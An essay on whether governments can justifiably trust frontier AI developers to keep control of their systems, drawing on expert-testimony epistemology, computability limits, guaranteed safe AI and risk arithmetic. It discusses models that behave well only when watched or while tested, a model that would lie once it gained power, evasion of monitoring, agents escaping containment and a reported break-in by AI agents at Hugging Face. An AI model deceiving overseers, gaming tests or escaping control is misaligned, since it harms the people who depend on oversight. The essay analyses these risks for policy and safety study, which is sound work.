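# Can a state ever be justified in trusting its own developers to control frontier AI?

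## What it means for a state to trust its AI developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. Their models increasingly work as agents, programs that plan, use software tools and carry out long tasks with little human supervision. Governments therefore have to decide how far to rely on these companies to control their own systems. A government that trusts its developers to do this has less reason to regulate them or to negotiate with rival states over safety.

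The outcome at issue is loss of control, in which AI systems durably act outside effective human control and people cannot readily reverse it. An agent that escapes a test environment for an afternoon has failed, sometimes badly, but this is not loss of control because people can still shut it down and repair the damage. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 all address loss of control.

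Developers have three main defences. Alignment is how far a model pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching. Containment means technical barriers that limit what a model can reach or affect, such as a test environment with no route to the internet. Monitoring means checking a model's reasoning and actions for misbehaviour, and monitorability is how reliably an overseer can detect misbehaviour through those checks. Huang and colleagues divide the risk along similar lines, into misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and the evasion of monitoring. They score a model on each and multiply the scores, so one strong defence can lower the overall risk score. However, a capable model with bad aims would also have a motive to defeat the barriers and the monitors, so one fault could weaken all the defences together.

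### The claim a government would have to believe

"Our companies have this under control" is too loose to be true or false. Written out, the claim is something like this:

> The country's developers will keep systems S under control throughout period T, with probability at least p, against failures of type F.

No evidence can count for or against the claim that a state can trust its AI developers until someone specifies which systems, period, standard and kind of failure the claim covers. Without those details, a defender can dismiss any failure as outside the claim.

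The systems in question, S, might include only the products on sale, or also the models that companies run internally, or successors not yet built. In the early summer of 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary 30-day safety review for new frontier models. David Sanger and Dustin Volz reported that September that the review does not cover open-source models. Even a perfect record in it would support a claim only about the models that companies chose to submit. Developers also differ. When Huang and colleagues ran 13 models through simulated scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 failed comparatively rarely and Google's Gemini 3 Pro more often, although the two were about equally capable. Both companies are American, and a government that trusts "its developers" has to trust all of them. If five companies each had an independent 99 percent chance of keeping control, the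 chance that all five would succeed would be about 95 percent.

Whether trust is justified also depends on the period it covers. A risk of 1 percent a year comes to nearly 10 percent over a decade, and the yearly risk may not stay constant as the systems grow more capable. Tests also go out of date, since results from this year's model are only weak evidence about a model that developers will train next year by other methods.

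Trusting developers to control frontier AI could mean believing they have a 90 percent chance of success or a 99.9999 percent chance, and these beliefs require very different amounts of evidence. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, 30 trials in a row without a failure are roughly enough to put the failure rate below one in ten. Getting it below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, and only if the trials resemble real use.

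*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes three routes to loss of control. Companies and armies may come to depend on automation so heavily that switching it off would be ruinous. An individual may deliberately release a capable agent without safeguards. Automated AI research may advance faster than the safeguards meant to govern it. A developer can do a good deal about its own automated research and something about a rogue employee, but very little about the slow spread of dependence through an economy, which results from thousands of other people's decisions. A government could therefore have excellent grounds for trusting a company to stop an agent from escaping, but no grounds for thinking the company could prevent that dependence.

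### Being confident and being entitled to confidence

Once the four letters have values, officials may believe the result, but that does not settle whether they should. *Experts* (Goldman 2001) gives an example of the difference. You are resting in a parked car with your eyes closed, and you hear someone nearby describe the make and colour of each passing car. It is reasonable to believe him. Then you open your eyes and find that he is wearing a blindfold and facing away from the road. Even if he guessed every car correctly and you felt sure of him, you no longer have grounds for believing him.

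Confidence is warranted, in this sense, when it is no stronger than the holder's evidence supports, however things turn out. A government that trusted its developers without checking them would have been lucky if it got through the decade unharmed. Its confidence would have been warranted if it had examined strong evidence and relied on it in proportion, even if it then had the bad luck to suffer a disaster.

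Goldman argues that trusting people by default doesn't help a listener when experts contradict each other, because the listener cannot accept both. He is replying to Tyler Burge, who holds that people may accept what others tell them unless they have stronger reasons not to. Any government deciding whether to take its AI developers at their word faced this problem in September 2026. Sanger and Volz report that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of mass extinction within a decade above 10 percent, while Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said the cybersecurity industry had ginned up the new round of fear.

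A government facing this dispute has to judge experts as a layman. The philosopher John Hardwig thought that a layman's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind, because the layman lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman answers that a layman can have his own reasons to think that an expert has good reasons. For example, a minister who cannot follow an alignment paper can still find out whether anyone outside the company has repeated the experiment.

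Unlike Goldman's layman, who lacks the time or ability to become an expert, a state can hire experts. The United States has done so at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that tests frontier models. But a non-expert must still decide which of those experts to believe and how much weight to give their findings. Goldman asks how a layman can rank two experts, while a state faces the harder question of whether the better one is good enough. His definition of expertise requires a substantial number of true beliefs about a subject, not just more knowledge than the public has. A developer may well understand its models better than anyone else and still not meet that standard for future systems.

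### Five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five sources of evidence that a layman can use, and says the list may not be complete. A state could obtain evidence corresponding to each. In the table, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. An independent evaluator is a body outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety claims.

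| Goldman's source of evidence | What a state could learn about its developers |
|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Whether the developer has a written safety case for a named system, and which objections it has failed to answer |
| Agreement by other experts | Whether researchers elsewhere reach the same conclusion from tests of their own |
| Appraisal by third parties | What independent evaluators found, how long they had, and what the developer kept from them |
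| Interests and biases | Who paid for the evaluation, who holds shares, and whose career depends on a launch |
| Track record | What the developer predicted about its models in advance, and how often it was right |

Arguments are the hardest of these for an outsider to use, because a safety case consists mostly of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth only specialists can judge. But if one side keeps producing rebuttals that the other cannot answer, a layman can take this as some sign that it knows more, even without being able to check any single rebuttal. Goldman warns that quick, polished delivery is weak evidence of expertise, because well-coached witnesses have it too. A government would therefore learn very little from a hearing in which company executives speak unopposed. It would learn more by putting the safety case to informed critics and recording which of their objections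 went unanswered.

Agreement among experts counts only so far as they are independent of one another, and Goldman makes the point exact with Bayes's rule. Let X and Y be two experts who both say that a system is safe. Y's opinion adds something to X's only if

> P(Y says safe | X says safe, and it is safe) > P(Y says safe | X says safe, and it is not safe).

Suppose that X would call a safe system safe 90 percent of the time and an unsafe one safe 30 percent of the time. A verdict of "safe" from X then multiplies the odds of safety by three. If Y is equally accurate and judges independently, two such verdicts multiply the odds by nine. But if Y agrees with X 80 percent of the time whether or not the system is safe, Y's agreement multiplies the odds by 0.8 divided by 0.8, or one, and the combined factor stays at three. Because a few companies in the field share methods and staff, several laboratories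 that vouch for the same training technique may amount to little more than one opinion. The same reasoning applies to warnings. Sanger and Volz mention a letter from more than 1,300 computer scientists who called for a slowdown, and its weight as evidence depends on how many of them reached that view independently.

Third-party appraisals have the same problem. Goldman treats ratings and credentials as a form of agreement, because certifiers approve people who have mastered the methods the certifiers accept. An independent evaluator that runs only the developer's tests is likely to miss whatever the developer missed.

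Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs to show how interests can bias experts. Studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for studies sponsored by drug companies. Such a gap can arise without anyone lying. Information about experts' interests is also among the easiest kinds for a layman to get. A bias common to a whole field is harder to detect, because the experts a government would consult have it too.

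Removing a conflict of interest can also deprive a government office of expertise. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and a senior adviser at CAISI, joined the board and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. The Foundation states in *Paul Christiano joins OpenAI Foundation Board* (2026) that he will recuse himself in his government role from all OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. The recusal protects CAISI's judgements from his tie to the company, but it also means the office must evaluate models without someone who has spent years on that work.

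Goldman considers track record perhaps the best source of evidence about which experts to trust, because laypeople can eventually check some claims that only experts could assess at first. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right earns the trust of people who know no astronomy. A state could likewise have developers write down beforehand what a model will and will not do, then compare the forecast with what happens, including incidents such as the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents at the AI company Hugging Face.

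The method is weakest for the prediction that matters most, that developers will keep control of their most capable systems. Huang and colleagues observe that loss of control is fully observable only after the fact, when restoring control may no longer be feasible. Laymen therefore can't check this prediction in time to act on the answer. A track record has to consist of smaller predictions about weaker systems, and someone has to argue that success with those carries over to the most capable ones.

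A lead over rivals is not in the table because a country is hardly more likely to be a year ahead if its developers can control their systems than if they cannot. By Bayes's rule, the lead is therefore little evidence of control. Chips, money and talent put a country ahead in either case, and a company that skips safety tests may get ahead sooner. A government could use a year's lead to commission outside tests, wait to see whether developers' predictions come true, and hold back a launch if the results are bad. If the companies spend the whole year building the next model, the government will have no more reason to trust them than it did at the start.

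### Why the answer matters to other states

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that loses control of its AI in a hurried bid for superiority jeopardises the security of every state. If so, these judgements are not a matter for that state's regulators alone. A capable system that copies itself between data centres and steals money to pay for its plans could do both across borders. This argument rests on scenarios and applies to the gravest failures. A breach that engineers close within days does not endanger other states in the same way.

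According to the paper, if states don't coordinate, a state's decision to start fully automated AI research depends on how likely it thinks a loss of control is. Officials who fear falling behind might accept even a double-digit risk, but those who put the risk near zero have nothing to weigh against the expected gains and no safety reason to make concessions to a rival for the sake of restraint. If they are wrong, people in countries that had no say in the decision share the consequences.

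A state with warranted confidence in its developers would still have some reasons to bargain with its rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues hold that a state threatens its peers' survival even if it succeeds in controlling a highly capable AI, and that those peers may respond with sabotage. Proof that American developers could control such a system would reassure Beijing about accidents, but it might also make Beijing more afraid of how the United States would use the system.

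On 10 September 2026, reporters asked President Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction, and he replied, "No, I don't have any" (Business Standard, *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*, 2026). He worried instead that if the country did not "win AI", "we're going to be put in a very bad position", and he put the American lead over China at about a year. Of the four terms of the claim, his answer specifies only the type of failure, and the one fact he offered, the lead, is not evidence of control. He may have had evidence that he did not mention, but Sanger and Volz quote Michael Garcia, a former official of the federal cybersecurity agency, on a "fear of getting ahead of the president" within the administration. If that fear makes officials hesitate to bring him bad news, his lack of concern is a poor guide to what his government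 knows.

His tone has since shifted somewhat. In September he also called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. *'China has no guardrails'* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that by early November he was telling CBS that the risks were manageable and that he didn't "mind guardrails", so long as they did not put the country behind China. On 19 November, at a summit in Shenzhen, he described AI as "almost completely good" with some "bad elements" to manage, and again opposed "robust regulation" (*'AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'*, Hindustan Times, 2026). Calling the risks manageable is at least a claim about control, but it doesn't specify who would manage them or how anyone would know that they had succeeded.

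Christiano, who advises the same government, set a different standard in his *personal statement on joining the openai board* (2026), where he wrote that the world should judge OpenAI and all other developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices, so a government cannot cite his appointment as a reason for trust. He does not think the industry is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he puts the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three. Under his standard, a government would give weight to outside test results and to predictions that came true, but none to private assurances. A careful company might resent this, because even if it had its systems well under control, a government would not be entitled to believe so unless outsiders could check.

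## Whether certainty about control is possible in principle

Christiano's standard assumes that outsiders could check whether a developer has its systems under control. Some researchers argue that no check could establish that a sufficiently advanced AI is under control. If they are right, a government could never be justified in trusting its developers to control such an AI, however careful they were and however closely anyone inspected them.

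### Why no program can test every program for harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues from computability theory, the study of which questions a computer program can answer. The theory's most famous negative result concerns the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run for ever. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no procedure can do this correctly in every case.

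The paper treats a superintelligent machine, one far more intelligent than the most gifted people, as a program R that takes in the state of the world, D, and acts on the result. To contain the machine, people would have to stop R whenever running it on D would harm humans, and let it run otherwise. They would need a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and always says correctly whether harm will follow. The proof that no such procedure exists goes like this:

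1. Take any program M and any input I. M runs in isolation, so it cannot hurt anyone by itself.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs M on I and then, if M ever finishes, does something that certainly harms people.
3. HaltHarm harms people if M halts on I, and it harms nobody if M runs for ever.
4. Suppose that Harm exists, and apply it to HaltHarm. Its answer reveals whether M halts on I.
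5. M and I could have been anything, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Nothing can do that, so Harm does not exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend the result to superintelligence by assuming that such a machine could simulate any program, which would make judging the machine as hard as judging every program.

The proof is valid, but it rules out much less than the paper's title suggests. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge replied the following month in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). CSER accepts that no procedure can judge arbitrary programs, but points out that engineers are interested in particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras's theorem has a proof. Engineers can also write a program so that it is easy to check. CSER also rejects the further assumption,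 because a system could surpass people at every task they routinely face without running arbitrary programs.

Alfonseca and colleagues concede part of this. They note that many individual programs are still predictable despite the halting result, and that a procedure that tolerates some mistakes might still judge harm with an arbitrarily small error rate, though never zero. The headline of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, omits these qualifications.

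The paper defines containment as stopping every harmful run and permitting every harmless one, so the theorem doesn't rule out a checker that blocks every program it can't prove safe. Such a checker would block many harmless programs but would never pass a harmful one. Time limits also matter, because no general method can determine whether a program will ever halt, but running it for a million steps shows whether it halts within that limit. The theorem covers all programs, with no time limit and no errors, whereas a government's claim about its developers covers certain systems over a limited period, with a probability below one. The theorem therefore rules out a universal and infallible test for dangerous AI, but it doesn't refute the government's claim.

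The practical difficulty remains severe. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate it with "busy beavers", tiny abstract computers that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. When their paper came out, mathematicians had identified the busy beavers only among machines with fewer than five internal states, and any method of finding them must grow more complex without limit as the number of states rises. Alfonseca and colleagues believe, but do not prove, that judging whether a vastly larger machine will harm people is harder still. CSER agrees that a system that is predictable in principle may still surprise its makers, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

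### When the same tests fit a safe model and a dangerous one

A government that gives up on proof could rely on tests instead, but Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025) that tests can't justify confidence in control either. He compares two rules that a language model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell humans the truth until it gains power over them at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Every possible observation before that date fits both rules equally well. The date has passed, but the same argument works with any later date.

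The puzzle is older than AI. The philosopher Nelson Goodman coined the word "grue" for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the same evidence seems to support incompatible predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. Philosophers call this underdetermination, because the evidence does not determine which theory is true.

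Bayes's rule shows exactly what the argument establishes. Let A be the hypothesis that the model is honest, B the hypothesis that it is honest only until it has power, and E the results of all the tests so far. Then

> P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(E | A) / P(E | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

Both hypotheses predict the test results equally well, so the likelihood ratio is one and the tests leave the odds unchanged. Those odds can still favour one hypothesis. People are entitled to expect green emeralds, for example, because nothing they know about minerals would make a stone's colour depend on when someone looks at it.

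The natural reply to Arvan is that his argument applies to every prediction from experience, including the prediction that a bridge will still be standing next week, and everyone accepts that trust in bridges can be justified. The history of bridges shows, however, that the justification comes from theory as well as experience. People in the 1870s had seen plenty of bridges stand but lacked a good theory of when one would fall. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), about 25 percent of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theoretical understanding of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent a decade.

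AI developers have no comparable theory of their models, and there is also reason to take the bad hypothesis more seriously for a model than for a bridge. A model, unlike a bridge, can recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass the same tests, and earn the same rewards in training, as one that always behaves well. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that this case is hard to rule out by testing, because every conclusion from tests assumes that the tests resemble real use.

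The conditions in which a system is used also change. A self-driving car may cover a million miles safely, but if other drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, that record becomes weaker evidence about the next million miles. A powerful AI would help create situations that nobody had tested, so the paper advises developers to assume that conditions will shift. The most important situation is also the hardest to test, because, as Arvan observes, no language model has ever had power over humanity. Researchers can only simulate the experience and hope that the result carries over.

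Still, the hypothesis that a model behaves well only when watched isn't quite like grue, because it is both plausible and testable. If it is true, the model will misbehave when it fails to detect that it is being watched. Arvan's dated rule can't be tested before its date, but there is little reason to think that any model has learned it. His argument is strongest for a model that waits until it really holds power, because no experimenter could safely create the conditions that would expose it.

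Arvan argues that researchers can't avoid the problem by looking inside the model, because whatever they learn about its internal workings also comes from a small sample of the situations it could face. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue more narrowly that the usual methods, which try to match patterns inside a model to beliefs, desires or intentions, are too fragile to give the results the field needs. Better methods might overcome that criticism, but Arvan's claim covers every possible method. To establish it, he would need to show that no theory of how training shapes a model could ever make the dangerous hypothesis unlikely. The existence of infinitely many rival hypotheses doesn't show that, since there are infinitely many for bridges as well.

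Arvan concludes that societies can make AI behave adequately only as they do with people, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. The comparison is sensible, since states already trust generals whose loyalty no test can prove. But a general who plans a coup has to fear arrest if it fails. Deterrence works only while people can catch and punish the offender, and they could no longer do so after losing control of an AI.

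### Whether an aligned system could be beyond control

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote in a statement the company published on 30 November 2026 that even if developers built perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

People could remain formally in charge of an AI system that meant them nothing but good, yet not know when to overrule it. This seems contradictory, because a system that perfectly pursues what people intend should keep them in charge if they intend to stay in charge. But a minister could be in this position if his brilliant and loyal adviser drafted every decision in a language he couldn't read. He would still sign each paper and could refuse at any time, but he would have no idea when he should. If he had given the adviser a mistaken instruction years ago, he couldn't see its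 effects in the drafts. His control would depend entirely on the adviser's loyalty and good judgement.

The statement includes no proof that this must happen, and people control many things they don't understand. An amateur who can't follow a chess program's reasoning can still see whether it has won, and can switch it off. Control depends on whether people can check and reverse the results, which gets harder as the system's plans lengthen and their effects take longer to appear.

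Altman and Brockman propose limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first threshold would focus on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. A News traces the proposal to an essay that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published on 22 November.

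To locate the thresholds, OpenAI suggests perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a passage of N words, or pieces of words, it is

> perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th item before seeing it. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of ten, and lower scores mean better prediction. The measure is precise and hard to argue with, but companies can compare scores only if they use the same text and divide it up in the same way. A low score also doesn't tell a regulator whether a model can break into a bank or deceive its overseers.

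OpenAI has an interest here. It says that pausing work on its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and common standards would spare it from bearing such disadvantages alone. Even so, the statement is awkward for any government that plans to rely on its companies' alignment work, because the leaders of one of those companies think that even complete success in that work might not be enough for systems far beyond human understanding. They don't say that control is impossible, and limits that loosen as confidence increases make sense only if there can be good reasons for greater confidence.

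### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose "guaranteed safe AI", a way to get much stronger assurance than tests can give. It has three parts, each with weaker and stronger forms.

| Part | What it does | A weak form | A strong form |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicts what would happen in the world as a result of the AI's output | A simulator that learned from data and that nobody can inspect | A model of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited |
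| Safety specification | Defines mathematically which effects are acceptable | Human judges who go by intuition | Formal rules that cover safety comprehensively |
| Verifier | Shows that the AI meets the specification, according to the world model | A few improvised tests | A proof short enough for a person to read and check |

One of the paper's examples is an AI system that screens DNA sequences before laboratories make them. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the specification requires the system to reject sequences that someone could use to produce a pathogen. For each sequence, the system must verify that the risk of harmful use is below a conservative limit.

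This design avoids many of the problems described above. It doesn't need to judge every possible program, because it can reject any program it cannot prove safe. People also don't need to know the AI's true goals. If the verifier must approve each output before it takes effect, a model that behaved well in tests so that it could misbehave later would still need the verifier's approval to act. Nor do people need to be as clever as the system, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and a program of a few hundred lines can do the checking.

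However, the guarantee is only as good as the world model. If a proof covers n steps and the world model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step, the paper's lower bound on the probability that the system stays within its specification is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Even with a flawless proof, this bound over a thousand steps is about 37 percent if ε is one in a thousand, and 99.9 percent if ε is one in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least states the assumptions where a regulator can challenge them. They also argue that if AI can plan reliably enough to endanger humanity, it must be possible to build accurate world models. This second argument is weaker, because such an AI's world model might be accurate but impossible for humans to read or audit. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a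 model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and easy to interpret. They suggest that the verifier consider a range of things people might do and require safety for all of them.

The specification may be an even bigger obstacle, because nobody can yet define "harm" in a form that a verifier could use. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and on many facts about their life, and reasonable people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could substitute something easier to measure, such as the number of complaints, but a capable system might then reduce complaints by discouraging people from making them. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge all this and reply, fairly, that most other approaches to AI safety also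 need a formal statement of what the system should do, but this doesn't solve the problem.

Narrower specifications are more promising. The paper mentions machines that provably reject logins without the right credentials, and AI chips that provably work only in one place or that people can shut down remotely. A government could therefore hope for proofs about some of the ways a system might escape, but hardly for a proof that an economy will not become dependent on AI, because nobody could say precisely when that has happened.

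There has been real progress by 2026, mostly in this narrower direction. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into the approach, according to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*. The original plan was to build a general "gatekeeper" for powerful AI and to win international agreement that such AI should operate only behind one. ARIA later called off its search for a team to develop specialised AI for the purpose. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), reports that the £18 million set aside for that work has gone to mathematical tools instead. She also judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before,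 so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

In September 2026 ARIA invited teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs, which a separate team will then try to break. The proofs will cover software that AI helps to write, not the frontier models themselves. If the work succeeds, an escaped agent would find fewer weaknesses to exploit, but a government would know no more about whether an agent would escape. Ammann adds that as machines take over more of the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine. An outsider who receives a proof also needs reason to believe that it describes the system actually in use.

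### What "ever" can mean without certainty

Nobody will have a proof that covers every system, every kind of harm and all future conditions. If justified trust required one, a state could never justifiably trust its developers to control frontier AI, and it couldn't trust bridges or aircraft either. The useful question is whether a government could ever get evidence about particular systems, before it had to act, that was strong enough to justify its confidence in them. Nothing in computability theory or the logic of induction rules this out. How far short of certainty that confidence could fall depends on how much harm a failure would do.

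Such confidence would also expire. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that developers could put a system into use for a fixed period, after which it would shut down or switch to a safe mode unless it passed verification again. In the meantime, monitors would look for signs that the world model was wrong. A shorter period gives the verifier less to prove. A government could likewise trust a named model for a stated number of months, and withdraw that trust if the developer changed the model or could not renew the evidence. This would work well for failures that people can notice and repair. It would not protect against a system that nobody could switch off when the period ended, so before the period began, the government would need evidence that the system could be switched off.

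## How much certainty the stakes demand

A government without proof that its developers can control frontier AI has to decide how much evidence is enough. Richard Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that the evidence alone cannot settle this. Scientists never completely verify a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. In his examples from factory quality control, an inspector should want much more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

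The stakes determine how much confidence a state needs before it acts, but they don't change how much confidence the evidence supports. If the evidence supports 99 percent confidence that a developer will keep control of a model, it does so whether the model sorts post or runs a power grid, though 99 percent may be enough for sorting post and too little for running a power grid.

Rudner argued that anyone who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value. He was answering the objection that scientists should only report probabilities and let society decide which are high enough. That division of work would suit AI policy, since developers and evaluators could estimate the risk and an elected government could set the limit. But by the time ministers see an estimate, someone in a company has decided how much checking was enough to support it.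 A company can lose no more than it has, while the public could lose far more, so the company may stop checking too soon by the public's standards.

### The break-even risk

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a drawbridge that has begun to lift. Any sensible passenger would refuse, since the jump would save five minutes but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car.

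A government can put its own choice in the same terms. Let B be what society gains if its developers go ahead with a system and keep control of it, L what society loses if the result is a catastrophe, and c the chance of that catastrophe. On average, going ahead is worth (1 − c)B − cL. If holding back would leave things as they are, with a value of zero, going ahead is better only while c is below

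> c* = B / (B + L).

Suppose the catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as success would be good. Then c* is about 0.1 percent, and the government would need to be at least 99.9 percent confident that its developers would avoid the catastrophe.

Holding back a model for a year mostly delays its benefits, so B is the value of having them a year sooner, not the value of everything AI might bring. L is harder to estimate. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. For the 10¹⁶ future people in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate, the same chance amounts to 10 billion. Häggström takes the first figure seriously but doesn't consider it decisive, because decision theorists still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. He considers the second unnecessary when everyone now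 alive is at risk.

The worry about tiny probabilities is called "Pascal's mugging". If any chance of a large enough disaster counts, an extreme enough story could be used to forbid almost anything. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. That is a good reason to take the present risk seriously, but it is less help to a government deciding how small the risk must become, because the objection returns as the probability shrinks. The paper also addresses the complaint that nobody has objective probabilities for AI, replying that engineers had no large statistical trials before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* either. Because doing nothing is also a choice, risk managers routinely work with imprecise and contested expert judgements.

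Doing nothing may not leave things as they are, however, because a less careful rival might build the system instead. Let h be the chance that the rival causes the catastrophe if the state holds back, and g the chance that the rival causes it if the state goes ahead. Going ahead then removes h − g of risk from elsewhere, and the break-even becomes roughly

> c* = [B + (h − g)L] / (B + L).

The numbers in the table are invented. L is again 1,000 times B. A rival left to itself has a 50 percent chance of building the system and, if it does, a 10 percent chance of causing the catastrophe, so h is 5 percent.

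| Invented case | h | g | Highest tolerable risk (c*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no rival | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| The rival gives up if the state gets there first | 5% | 0% | 5.1% |
| The rival carries on, slightly more safely | 5% | 4% | 1.1% |
| The rival hurries to catch up | 5% | 6% | None |

A state can tolerate about fifty times as much risk if its rival is careless but would give up once beaten. Most of that increase disappears if the rival would carry on anyway, and no level of risk is acceptable if the race makes the rival cut corners. Officials would also tolerate more risk than the table shows if they dread a rival's success, and less if they expect to share the benefits.

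A government might accept a 4 percent chance of catastrophe from its own developers because it thinks the chance would be 5 percent if a careless rival built the system instead. Choosing the smaller danger does not give it grounds to trust its developers, since the rival's carelessness does not make them safer. The government also has a strong reason to negotiate with the rival, because an agreement that kept the rival from building the system would remove the justification for taking the 4 percent risk.

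### How the risk adds up

Developers release one model after another, and each may bring its own risk. If each generation has a chance c of causing a catastrophe, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n generations is

> 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ.

A risk of 1 percent per generation compounds to about 9.6 percent over ten generations. Häggström considers a 2 percent risk per release and concludes that after a few dozen releases humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. At that rate, extinction becomes more likely than survival after 35 releases, which five companies each releasing two such models a year would reach in three and a half years. To keep the total risk over ten generations below 1 percent, developers would have to hold the average to about 0.1 percent per generation.

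The risks from successive generations may not be independent. If the only danger is a 1 percent chance that a shared training method has a fatal flaw, the total risk over ten generations cannot exceed 1 percent, because all ten either have the flaw or lack it. Either way, a government should compare the risk of each release with what that release adds. If it justified every release by the same hoped-for cures for disease, it would count those cures ten times.

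### Whether a bomb would ignite the air

Scientists on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build an atomic bomb, had to judge whether the first explosion would start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Rudner thought it would be instructive to know what probability they had required before accepting that it would not, but the accounts conflict.

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group in Berkeley whether an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and release enough energy to keep the reaction going. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the Los Alamos laboratory, told his superior, Arthur Compton, about the concern. Hans Bethe, who became head of the bomb project's theoretical division, told Horgan this story in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Bethe worked through the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", and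 Emil Konopinski later did a much fuller calculation at Los Alamos.

In a 1946 report, Konopinski and two colleagues compared the energy that burning nitrogen would produce with the energy that the hot air would radiate away. Where the physics was uncertain, they chose the more dangerous assumption. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the losses always exceeded the gains, so a fire would go out. They still called further work "highly desirable" because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

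Häggström takes that ending as a sign that the project's leaders went ahead with the first test, Trinity, in July 1945 without knowing it was safe. But the report came after the test, so it is weak evidence of what they knew at the time. Jason Matheny, then director of Georgetown University's research centre CSET, wrote that physicists showed ignition to be impossible only after Trinity, and that by one account Enrico Fermi had put the chance as high as 10 percent. But Bethe recalled that the matter was absolutely clear before the test, and that Fermi took bets on the end of the world as a joke to relieve the tension.

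The most famous number in the story comes from the writer Pearl Buck, who published an interview with Compton in 1959. She reported that he would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of vaporising the earth had been above about three in a million, and that the result was slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, who never saw the calculations, and that ignition was "simply impossible", not a matter of probabilities. Bethe had been less definite soon after the war, when, according to Time, he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely".

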